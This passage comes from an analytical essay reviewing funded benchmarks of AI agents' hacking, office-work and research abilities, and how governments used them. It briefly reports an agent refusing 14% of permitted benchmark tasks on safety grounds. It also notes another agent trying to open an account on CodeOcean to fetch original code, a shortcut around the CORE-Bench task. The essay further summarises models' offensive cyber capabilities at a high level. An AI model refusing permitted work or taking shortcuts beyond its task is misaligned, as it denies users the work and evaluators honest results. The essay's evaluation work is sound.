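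| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's test) | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's test) | February 2026 | 100% |

Open Philanthropy had worried about scores that jump from below 10% to above 50%. On Cybench, this rise took 19 months, with five intermediate records, so observers had a fair amount of warning. Progress seems to have been faster at the end, when the score rose by 34 points in two months, although Anthropic used different tasks and its own testing set-up, which could account for part of the increase.

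In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved all 35 tasks on each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues had intended the benchmark to stay relevant "for years to come", but it lasted about a year and a half.

Anthropic also corrected its earlier Cybench figures, which were too low because its grading had marked some successful answers as wrong. Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks because of limits in its own infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues had written a solution script for each task and run it automatically to confirm that the task could be solved, but this check could not prevent mistakes in other people's copies of the tasks.

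The later scores may also reflect memorisation, because the competitions had published detailed solutions to their puzzles. In 2024 this hardly mattered, since nearly half of the tasks were newer than the training data of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, a new model could have trained on all of the tasks and their solutions. A perfect score from Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of skill than the same score would have been in 2024, though the models' later work on real software makes it unlikely that they had merely memorised the answers.

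Cybench met the continuous scale criterion best of the three Cs, and its hardest puzzles were also long enough for the call. Its weak point was construct validity, because a contest puzzle has a known goal, a designed solution, and usually a small set of files to search.

### BountyBench

The Stanford group accepted this criticism of its own work, writing in *BountyBench* that "CTFs [capture-the-flag contests] are not real-world tasks" (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). This second benchmark, which also acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, is based on flaws in software that people use.

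Many organisations pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 25 open-source systems as they were before 40 such flaws were fixed. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. One system is Lunary, a platform for AI developers that has paying customers. A missing check in Lunary let a user delete another organisation's project.

Each flaw yields three tasks, in which an agent has to find the flaw without being told where it is, exploit it after being told about it, or repair it. A program marks the first task by running the agent's attack on the faulty software and then on repaired copies. If the attack works on the original but fails on a copy with one particular flaw repaired, the agent has found that flaw. This is more informative than a captured flag, which shows that an agent got in but not which weakness it used. The program marks a repair by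 checking that a known attack now fails and that the software still works normally.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. The best at finding flaws was OpenAI's commercial coding agent Codex CLI, running the model o3, which found five of the 40. Exploiting known flaws was much easier, and an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of them. The two Codex agents repaired 90%. The commercial coding agents were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them, perhaps because their tools are meant for editing code, while the group's own agents were about equally good at both.

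Codex with o3 also refused to continue 14% of the time on safety grounds, so its scores probably understate what it could do. Open Philanthropy had asked for measures of how competent agents are when they cooperate.

The dollar values are the most original part of the design, but the totals are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues reported that the agents repaired flaws worth $69,508 and found flaws worth $9,700. Those figures add up the results of all eight agents, so a flaw that every agent repaired counts eight times. No single agent earned more than $3,720 for finding flaws or $14,422 for repairing them. The agent that earned $14,422 repaired 36 of the 40 flaws (90%), but its earnings were less than half of the largest bounty. If a repair is worth as much as a report, that agent missed the most valuable flaw and earned less than a third of the money available.

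A bounty is also a poor measure of harm. It shows what an organisation would pay for a report, but a criminal who exploited the same flaw might cause far more damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their totals left out the harm from attacks. A few thousand dollars of bounties also falls far short of what Open Philanthropy meant by consequential tasks.

To create the continuous scale, BountyBench varied how much the agent was told: nothing, the general type of weakness, the type and the title of the original report, or the whole report. Success rose with each addition. Knowing just the type nearly doubled the value of the weaknesses that agents found, from $9,700 to $18,705. The results of 2025 agents differed mainly when they had plenty of information. As agents improve, their results should start to differ on the harder versions of the same tasks too, which may keep BountyBench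 useful for longer than Cybench was.

Making the benchmark this realistic took a lot of work. Adding a system or a task took up to tens of hours, because bounty reports often leave out steps and somebody has to reproduce the attack. The marking also has gaps. A repair can pass the checks and still break something that nobody tested, and an agent that finds a real flaw outside the benchmark's list may get no credit.

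### CVE-Bench

Kang's group concentrated on severe flaws in websites. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 from the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, where each entry has a "CVE" number. All 40 became public during a six-week period in May and June 2024 and scored at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and another funder, Schmidt Sciences. According to Good Ventures' records, Kang's first grant came fourteen months before the benchmark appeared and the second came a month after.

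The agent attacks a working copy of the website and succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a secret table in its database, or logging in as the administrator. In the "one-day" version, the agent receives the public description of the flaw, as an attacker would just after the flaw became known. In the "zero-day" version, it has to find a flaw itself.

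Because any route to a successful attack counts, AutoGPT, one of the three agent designs that Zhu and colleagues tried, did better without a description of the flaw than with one. In one payroll system, it ignored the listed flaw and got in through an easier one on the login page. A criminal could use either flaw, so it seems right to count this as a successful attack, but the result then doesn't measure how well agents exploit the 40 selected flaws.

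Zhu and colleagues report their best one-day result inconsistently, as 13% in the introduction and 25% in the results section. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents, lists the original results as 10% for zero-day attacks and 12.5% for one-day attacks. The 12.5% rounds to the introduction's 13%, so the lower figure is probably right.

*CyberEvolver* also records two rounds of corrections. Researchers who audited the benchmark found problems with how it judged success, and version 2.0 included fixes. Version 2.1.0, which Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* dates to January 2026, stopped counting a file upload alone as a successful attack and required the agent to run its own code on the server. In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on the original version, so some of those successes might not count under the stricter rules. Even with a generous allowance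 for that, the rise over eleven months, from about one in eight, is very large.

CVE-Bench has better construct validity than Cybench, and its tasks are more obviously consequential, since each flaw could let an attacker take over a live website or its data. It is the weakest of the three on the continuous scale because attacks get no partial credit and the two versions of each task offer only a coarse gradation.

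### The other security grants

New York University's grant produced a different kind of benchmark from the other two. Open Philanthropy had described the grant as paying for a benchmark of "cyber operations capabilities", built with a partner called New Foundry. Alex Leader, who led the project, called the result a defensive benchmark in *Offensive Cyber Kill Chain Benchmark for LLM Evaluation*, an appeal for further money from around the start of 2026. The benchmark's website had three scenarios, with a fourth due that January. Leader wanted at least $2.85 million for an offensive counterpart covering whole attacks, from scouting a target to stealing its data, but had not yet raised any money. Three or four scenarios are few even by the call's relaxed standards, and there appear to be no public scores for leading models.

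The University of Maryland's grant also emphasised defence. Yizheng Chen planned to collect very difficult flaws that models had not seen in training and test whether agents could find, analyse and repair them, according to UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024). She also planned to develop defensive agents. No public benchmark from this grant or the one to Straumli has been found. Chen's two-year project was not due to end until late 2026, though Straumli has had longer.

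### From puzzles to real software

When the benchmarks were new, skill at puzzles was a poor guide to skill at attacking real websites. Zhu and colleagues ran the Cybench agent design on CVE-Bench with a version of GPT-4o. Even with the public description of each flaw, twice as many steps and five attempts, it exploited only 2.5% of the flaws. On Cybench, GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues explained that the design suits tasks with a clear target, while an attacker has to explore a real website at length to find out what to attack. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers, also warned that contest puzzles may not fully represent professional security testing.

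The models of 2026 were good at both. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in open-source and commercial software with little human steering, and could often turn them into working attacks. It also scored 83% on CyberGym, where an agent has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real projects from short descriptions, up from 67% for the previous Claude model. The rise in Cybench scores had thus correctly indicated a growing ability to hack real software. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar link for attackers without expertise. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people who knew nothing about security could solve a set of contest puzzles in under an hour. RAND thought it reasonable to assume that such people could soon exploit many unpatched systems, if they could not already.

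But Cybench did not show the most important change of early 2026, which was that Claude Mythos Preview was far more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.6. Both models had perfect scores. When Anthropic asked them to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably.

The Firefox result is limited because Anthropic tested the part of the browser that runs websites' code without the sandbox that normally confines it, and because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. After Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models.

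Harder tests also show that a perfect score on puzzles leaves much of an agent's hacking ability unmeasured. Berkeley RDI (2026), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a benchmark of 898 real flaws that agents have to turn into working attacks. With their safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview managed 157 and GPT-5.5 managed 120, according to *ExploitGym*. The better score, 17.5%, is the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on Cybench two years before.

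Anthropic summarised the findings of outside testers who had Mythos Preview attack simulated company networks. It was the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small company networks with weak security by itself. The simulations lacked the active defenders that real networks often have. The model failed in a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

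These results fit Luca Righetti's argument about tests of dangerous abilities. Agents that failed nearly all of Cybench in 2024 were also weak against real websites, so their low scores were rightly reassuring. In 2026, an agent with a perfect score might succeed against Firefox only twice in hundreds of attempts, or it might succeed reliably.

Newer benchmarks are meant to distinguish between models in ways that Cybench no longer can. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. According to Epoch AI, an agent progresses in stages from reaching the faulty code, to causing a crash, to taking full control, with the browser's usual defences in place. This is close to the partial credit that Open Philanthropy suggested in 2023, applied to one of the hardest targets in ordinary software. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular,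 a company that tests models for AI developers, is more realistic. Its agents target phones, databases and networks with their normal protections, and Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agents where to look. Like Anthropic, Irregular said it moved on because models were saturating the established tests, and many of those that remained relied on flaws whose solutions were already public.

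## The benchmarks of office work, software and research

A program can easily check whether an agent has captured a flag in a hacking exercise, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an agent has filled in a tax form sensibly or drawn the right conclusion from an experiment. The researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded outside hacking dealt with this difficulty in different ways. One group built an imaginary company, another had experts spend more than 4,000 hours carrying out research ideas, and others settled for short questions.

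### A simulated software company

Graham Neubig's grant, one of the two that defun had complained about, paid for TheAgentCompany. It is the closest to ordinary office work of the benchmarks from the call, and its subtitle repeats the call's title almost word for word.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) chose the jobs in *TheAgentCompany* using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its median salary, which gave high totals for jobs such as general manager, software developer, financial manager and nurse. They dropped nursing because it takes physical work, and chose a software company as the setting because such a company could employ people in most of the other jobs.

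The agent works as an employee of this firm. It has a computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and it can reach four internal websites, for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues on the chat site, each of whom has a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. The agent often has to message them because the instructions leave out something only a colleague knows.

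There are 175 tasks: 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and eight others. Open Philanthropy had described the grant as covering the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, but few of the tasks are in finance. One of the finance tasks is to complete part of a US tax form for research credits. The agent has to find the figures in the company's files, read the official instructions and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. It gets five points if all 16 answers on the form are right and three for asking the correct person.

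Every task has checkpoints like these. The score for a task is half the share of points earned, plus another half if the agent earns all of them:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Xu and colleagues give the example of a project manager's task at the end of a "sprint", a short planning period in software development. The agent did the first part well and then got stuck:

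| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished work to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Tell the people responsible | 1 of 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after the manager's comments | 0 of 1 |

The agent earned four of the eight points, and its score is half of that fraction, or 25%. With seven points it would have scored 44%, and with eight it would have scored 100%. The last point is therefore worth more than the other seven together. This makes sense if an employer has little use for a nearly finished job, but it puts a large jump at the top of a scale that was supposed to be continuous.

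In December 2024 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks and had an average score of 34.4%. When Xu and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% and had an average score of 39.3%. It took about 27 steps and cost $4.20 per task, or roughly $735 for a full run of the benchmark.

Doubling the score and subtracting the completion rate removes the completion bonus from these averages. Without the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 48% of the available points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 45%. GPT-4o completed only 8.6% of the tasks but earned about 25% of the points. The checkpoints thus did part of what Open Philanthropy wanted from partial credit, since they showed that GPT-4o could do a fair amount of the work while failing more than nine tasks in ten.

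The agents did better at software engineering than at some work that most people would find easier. Data science, administration and finance had the lowest success rates, and many models completed none of the tasks in these categories. Xu and colleagues suspected that AI companies had concentrated on programming, which has famous benchmarks and plenty of public training data, whereas companies keep their administrative and financial records private. Because software engineering makes up 39% of the tasks, the overall score also overstates how well agents do office work in general.

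Some of the failures were ones a person would rarely make. On the document website, a welcome message covered the page, and agents that read pages as text could not find the "x" to close it. Another agent could not find the right person on the chat site, so it gave a different user that person's name. Another asked a colleague called Alex whom it should meet next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi "on our frontend team", and the agent stopped without contacting her.

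In that last case, the model playing Alex also seems to have made up Chen Xinyi's job, since the firm's staff list has her as the human resources manager. Xu and colleagues checked the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found only one run spoiled by an ambiguous role description, but small inventions like this are easy to miss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the first round of results, also played all the colleagues and helped mark 51 tasks, including its own attempts, mostly where a simple keyword search was not enough.

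The larger weakness is that no people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows what an experienced office worker would score or how long the tasks would take. Xu and colleagues said they lacked the resources for a human comparison. They also chose fairly straightforward tasks that programs could mark, and left out work such as designing a system or thinking up a new product. They warned readers not to conclude from the scores that any particular job was about to disappear.

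Even so, *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the firm to test agents that have very large sets of tools, on the grounds that it was closer to real applications than other benchmarks. The 30% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because Google has released much stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro and agents improved greatly on several other benchmarks over the following year.

### Repairing software and rerunning published research

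It is much less clear what the Princeton grants produced. Open Philanthropy did not name the software engineering benchmark that it paid Karthik Narasimhan to develop. His group's SWE-bench was already public when the call opened, so the grant cannot have paid for its creation. No later benchmark can be matched to the grant with confidence.

Open Philanthropy also gave $739,866 to Koushik Sen's team at the University of California, Berkeley, for a software engineering benchmark. The team planned to use its own system for turning existing code into environments where agents can work. This grant is not among the 22 listed earlier. Including it brings the traced total to about $21.5 million, leaves about $3.5 million untraced, and raises the share for software, office work and business from 11% to 14%.

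Arvind Narayanan, also at Princeton, received a grant for a benchmark of AI research and development. The benchmark most likely to have come from it is CORE-Bench, which his group published in September 2024, but the connection is doubtful. In the *CORE-Bench* paper, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) thank a Princeton research centre and OpenAI for computing and access to models, but do not mention Open Philanthropy. The subject also doesn't match exactly, since two of the three fields covered are medicine and social science.

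CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by running the paper's code on its data. Attempts often fail because the code needs old versions of other software or the instructions are incomplete. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 event in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers, and found that the volunteers fully reproduced 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data.

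The benchmark uses 90 papers, each at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it gets a ready-made recipe for setting up the software. At the hardest, it has only the authors' instructions, and must install everything, work out which command to run and find the results. The agent might have to report a model's accuracy after ten rounds of training, or read a correlation off a chart. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times to allow for results that vary slightly between runs.

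AutoGPT solved 6.7% of the hardest tasks. The researchers then spent a few days adding hints about its common mistakes, such as a reminder to plan which software to install before running anything. The improved agent, using GPT-4o, solved 21%. It solved 60% at the easiest level and 58% at the middle one, where it had to run prepared instructions, so the main obstacle at the hardest level was installing the software. Spending more money did not help much. Successful attempts cost an average of $0.54, while failed ones cost $2.59, often because the agent kept trying to install the same thing.

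In one run the agent looked for the original code on CodeOcean, the website that hosts the papers' code, and tried to open an account there, but failed because it could not display the site. Siegel and colleagues then blocked the site in the version they released.

The Princeton group declared CORE-Bench solved less than 15 months after its release. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* records that the group did so after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than before when it ran inside Claude Code. *Insights*, the same site's collection of announcements, dates the declaration to 3 December 2025. Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the tasks with the group's own scaffold. It solved 78% with Claude Code, and correcting marking errors in nine tasks by hand raised the figure further.

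The older Opus 4.1 had done better with the Princeton scaffold than with Claude Code. The standard scaffold, meant to make comparisons between models fair, made the newer model look worse than Opus 4.1, which had scored 51%. Anyone following the leaderboard in late November 2025 would have thought that agents still failed about half of these tasks.

Solving every task in CORE-Bench also shows only that an agent can rerun well-organised code, not that it would notice when a study doesn't hold up. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the benchmark for using only projects already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose these deliberately, because checking a hundred ordinary papers at several hours each was impractical. They also required the code to run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command.

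### Checking whether findings hold up

The Center for Open Science and its partners tested this harder ability with a benchmark on replication, in which researchers repeat a study on new data to see whether the finding is true more generally. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies from psychology, economics, sociology and related fields that human teams had already tried to replicate. The findings of 20 studies had held up, and those of the other 19 had not. The benchmark is almost certainly a result of the grant, because the universities involved are the ones that Wu listed as sharing it.

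The agent gets the original paper and one claim from it. It extracts the study's details and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the results support the claim. Nguyen and colleagues split this work into 3,128 checkpoints, and had GPT-4o grade most of them by comparing the agent's work with the human team's documents.

The agents were good at running analyses and poor at finding data. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for carrying out the plan. But of the 19 studies whose data was on the web, it found at least one of the right sources for 12 and all the right sources for three. 7% of the links it returned were correct.

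GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team in 30 of the 39 studies, o3 in 26, GPT-4o in 24 and GPT-5-mini in 19. Declaring every finding sound would have matched the human team in 20. Yet GPT-5-mini scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting its results. Nguyen and colleagues counted an inconclusive answer as wrong, which may explain some of the gap, but an agent can evidently earn most of the partial credit and still do no better than chance on the main question of whether a finding is sound.

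The agents had a lot of help even with the 30 correct verdicts, and none went from a paper to a verdict entirely on its own. Nguyen and colleagues gave them the right data for the later stages so that an early failure would not ruin everything after it, and in the main test they also supplied analysis code. When GPT-5 had to write the code itself, it spent longer examining the data and so planned better, but it agreed with the human teams less often.

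### Biology questions and research ideas

FutureHouse received the largest grant of the call, but its first product, LAB-Bench, was not really a test of agents. It consists of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology, which involve tasks such as finding a fact in the literature, reading a figure, looking something up in a database or working out how to alter a DNA sequence. The call excluded tests of a model on its own, but Open Philanthropy allowed tasks that such a model could in theory manage, provided the grantee tested agents on them. Some of the LAB-Bench questions suit an agent with a browser and a database, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing research.

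FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to detect models that had trained on the public ones. It also tried to write questions that are hard for people, and expected that human scores might eventually stop being a useful comparison.

A harder successor, *LABBench2* (2026), appeared 21 months later, in April. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and often have to find or open the necessary files first. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model. A model that can pick the right answer often cannot produce it under more realistic conditions, so LAB-Bench scores overstated how useful the models would be to a biologist.

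Tatsunori Hashimoto's group at Stanford, which Open Philanthropy funded to test agents' ideas for machine-learning research, found a similar gap between what looks good and what works. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the group recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote ideas, and reviewers scored these and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible than the researchers' but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

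Reviewers could judge only the written proposals, and the group acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to assess, so it ran a second experiment. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea from the human and AI proposals. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

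Between the proposal and the finished paper, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. This erased the model's advantage, and on many of the measures the human ideas now scored higher. The first study alone would have suggested that models were already better than experts at an important part of research. The second result is not very precise, because it comes from only 43 projects, and it applies to the models of 2024. But it is strong evidence that expert opinion of a proposal is a poor substitute for trying it.

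This is probably the most informative work the call funded, apart from the work on hacking, but it is hardly a benchmark. Testing a new model the same way would take about another 4,000 hours of expert labour, and the model would be out of date by the time the testing finished. The AI system also only wrote proposals, while people did all the experiments.

### Machine-learning competitions, forecasts and money

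*ML Research Benchmark* (Kenney, 2024) requires the agent to run experiments itself. Kenney thanks Open Philanthropy in the paper for its funding. The seven tasks come from competitions at machine-learning conferences. The agent might have to train a language model on about 10 million words, shrink an existing model until it fits on a small device, or combine several specialised models into one. It gets 24 hours and a single powerful graphics processor, and it has to write all of the code. The score is the performance of the model it produces.

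Kenney ran two agents five times on each task. The agent using GPT-4o failed to produce a working model in 19 of its 35 runs, and the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 7. Kenney's averages leave out the failures, which hides most of this difference. On one task, for example, GPT-4o's average of 0.457 comes from a single successful run.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they appear. Three of the tasks test the agent's model on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers and guessing scores about 0.25. Several of the "successful" runs scored no higher. Claude's best attempt at combining models averaged two identical copies of one model, which gives back the original. Kenney concluded that neither agent could do research beyond producing a basic working version. That seems right, but the paper compares the agents only with a model's first answer to the same task,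 after a person had corrected the code. A comparison with the winners of the competitions would have shown how far the agents were from expert work.

Kenney published the benchmark in October 2024, soon after his company, the Algorithmic Research Group, received the larger of the two grants for this work. The earlier grant probably paid for most of the work.

ForecastBench, which cost Open Philanthropy only $100,000, avoids the problem of leaked answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 1,000 questions about future events that a program regularly renews. Nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts, so the models cannot have memorised them. The researchers also put 200 of the questions to expert forecasters and members of the public, and in 2024 the experts were more accurate than the best model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) objects that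 some of the questions, such as those about the ratings of professional chess players, have little practical importance. ForecastBench is slow to go out of date, but it measures predictions, and an agent could predict events very well without being able to do anyone's job.

The Cambridge project on data science was due to run for two years from July 2024. No public benchmark from it has been found. The 14 data science tasks in TheAgentCompany are a small substitute.

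No release of Harmony Intelligence's moneymaking benchmark is known either, although Good Ventures recorded that it would be public. The grant would have paid for little more than a few months of one engineer's time. Open Philanthropy spent about 0.2% of its $25 million on the project closest to Suleyman's million-dollar test, the call's example of an extremely consequential task.

Apart from these, Open Philanthropy funded projects at Jena, Boston, Oxford, Zürich and Minnesota. It described what each was meant to test but did not name the resulting benchmarks. In all, seven of the 17 known grants outside hacking, worth $7.6 million of the $13.3 million total, can be matched to published work.

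### Measured against the three Cs

The table includes CORE-Bench, although Open Philanthropy may not have paid for it.

| Work | Does the AI system act, or only answer? | Would the work take an expert hours? | Early result | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Acts | Nobody timed it | 24% of tasks completed | 30% in 2025 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Acts | Probably not | 21% of tasks solved | Declared solved after less than 15 months |
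| ReplicatorBench | Acts | Yes | 77% of verdicts correct, with help | Published only in 2026 |
| ML Research Benchmark | Acts | Yes | Basic working models, many failures | – |
| LAB-Bench | Answers | Mostly not | – | Harder successor after 21 months |
| Stanford experiments | Writes proposals | Yes, but people did the work | Ideas looked novel but worked less well | Too expensive to repeat often |
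| ForecastBench | Answers | No | Experts beat the best model | Questions renew themselves |

Four of the seven benchmarks test agents in the call's sense. Of these, only ReplicatorBench and ML Research Benchmark clearly use tasks that would take an expert several hours or more, and both have weaknesses that make their scores hard to interpret. TheAgentCompany may well include some tasks of that length, such as building a large database program from its source code, but without human completion times this is a guess. Open Philanthropy had asked for only one such task per benchmark, so the result is disappointing, even though the call allowed for funding easier benchmarks.

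Part of the reason is that most of the researchers wanted large, cheap or automatic benchmarks, while Open Philanthropy would have accepted ten or twenty tasks, human judges, and attempts that cost thousands of dollars. Xu and colleagues wrote 175 tasks that cost about $4 each, and they admitted that the need for automatic marking had kept the tasks simple. Siegel and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task. Kenney used just seven long tasks but still spent only about $43 per run. Large, cheap, automatic benchmarks are easier to publish and attract more users, and Open Philanthropy's stated preferences were apparently not enough to change that. Hashimoto's group, the exception, paid for human judgement, gave up repeatability, and caught a mistake that a cheaper test would have missed.

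Construct validity is better than in the tests of 2023, at least in the benchmarks where the agent acts. Agents search a company's files and ask colleagues for missing information, as office workers routinely do, whereas WebArena had no colleagues to ask. But the researchers usually removed the messiest part of the work. Siegel and colleagues excluded disorganised code, Nguyen and colleagues handed over the data that agents had failed to find, and Xu and colleagues avoided vague instructions. The agents were weakest at this sort of work, so a good score on any of these benchmarks probably overstates how well an agent would do in a real job.

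None of the tasks is consequential in the strong sense that Open Philanthropy meant. An agent that completed everything in TheAgentCompany would be a useful assistant in a software firm, but a sceptic could still doubt that it could run a project for six months. ReplicatorBench comes closer, because an agent that could reliably tell without help which published findings are sound would be valuable to every science. It was easier for the hacking benchmarks to include consequential tasks, because breaking into even one real website is a crime.

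Partial credit worked in TheAgentCompany, where it separated weak agents that could do some of the work from those that could do almost none, but it was misleading in ReplicatorBench. This is probably because the two benchmarks gave points for different things. TheAgentCompany mostly gave points for facts that a program can verify, such as whether a file exists or whether the agent contacted the right person. ReplicatorBench gave many of its points for documents that resembled a human team's, and a language model can write a convincing document about an analysis that has gone wrong.

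Scores can also jump on a finely divided scale. Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when somebody ran it in a different scaffold, with no change to the model or the tasks. Partial credit could have been a sign that the agent was getting close, but nobody could have used it to predict how much a better scaffold would add. A forecaster who relied on the leaderboard would have had a few days' notice instead of the months that Open Philanthropy wanted.

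Agents mastered CORE-Bench in less than 15 months and Cybench in about 18, while many of the grants ran for two years. The Center for Open Science received its grant in July 2024, and its team published ReplicatorBench in February 2026, with results for models that were at least six months old. Agents could have mastered ReplicatorBench before it was published if it had been as easy for them as CORE-Bench.

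## Whether the results informed judgments of risk

Open Philanthropy hoped that companies and governments would base precautions on the benchmarks' results, and that the results would bring sceptics and worried experts closer to agreement. Governments and AI companies used several of the benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that a score changed anyone's decision or opinion.

### Government tests of new models

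In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, tested two models before their public release. They reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and on OpenAI's o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes shared their initial findings with each developer before the model's release.

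The US institute ran both Cybench and LAB-Bench. The UK institute tested hacking with 47 other tasks, 32 of them private, and did not publish its biology results. In its 2025 successor call, Coefficient Giving cites these tests as evidence that evaluators were using benchmarks from the first call, and adds that evaluators have used other tasks privately. An earlier version of the successor call's page, from Open Philanthropy, also listed METR's tasks. The funder later removed them, presumably because METR had been ineligible for money from the first call.

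On Cybench, the US institute gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks. An attempt could last 100 messages, compared with 15 steps in the Stanford group's original test, and the agent had better tools. The institute also fixed bugs in some of the tasks. The same models did much better than they had at Stanford:

| Model | Stanford, single attempt | US institute, average attempt | US institute, at least one success in ten |
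|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | – | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | – | 34.5% | 45.0% |

(The institute used the August version of GPT-4o, so that row compares slightly different models.)

An official who relied on the Stanford figure for o1-preview would have underestimated the model's performance by more than half. This is a good argument for public benchmarks, because a second group could run the same tasks with a better agent and correct the first result. It also complicates the complaint about funding people who build agents, because earlier work on improving agents had made the government's measurements more accurate. The institutes' agents followed the pattern of ReAct, which Open Philanthropy had named as work it would not fund, and many tasks used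 a file-editing tool modelled on SWE-agent, which came from Karthik Narasimhan's group.

The differences between models are less certain. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more, all in code-breaking. But with 40 tasks, the standard error on each model's ten-attempt score was about 8 percentage points. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.5% in the November report and 35% in the December one, a difference of one task.

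Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the models' attempts and advised on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Officials may have learned more from this than from the percentages, since it is hard to say what solving 45% of contest puzzles means for a hospital or a bank. The UK institute's scores were easier to interpret because its reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need. The new Claude solved 90% of the tasks suited to a technically minded non-expert and 36% of those suited to someone with one to three years of experience in security.

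For biology, the US institute used five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets. The new Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could write and run programs. It matched them at reading tables and did clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and figures. The institute thought multiple-choice questions were most useful for revealing large gaps in a model's knowledge. Once a model did as well as experts, testers would need other methods, such as checking whether people with access to the model did better at real laboratory work.

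These results quickly reached the policy debate. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the biology results, along with tests of the model's safeguards, raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The biology results are fairly weak support for that claim, because Claude scored below the experts on three of the five sets and the institute had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons.

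The institutes drew no conclusion about release, and in both reports they warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. OpenAI left the institutes' tests out of its system card for o1, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks.

### Scores in company safety reports

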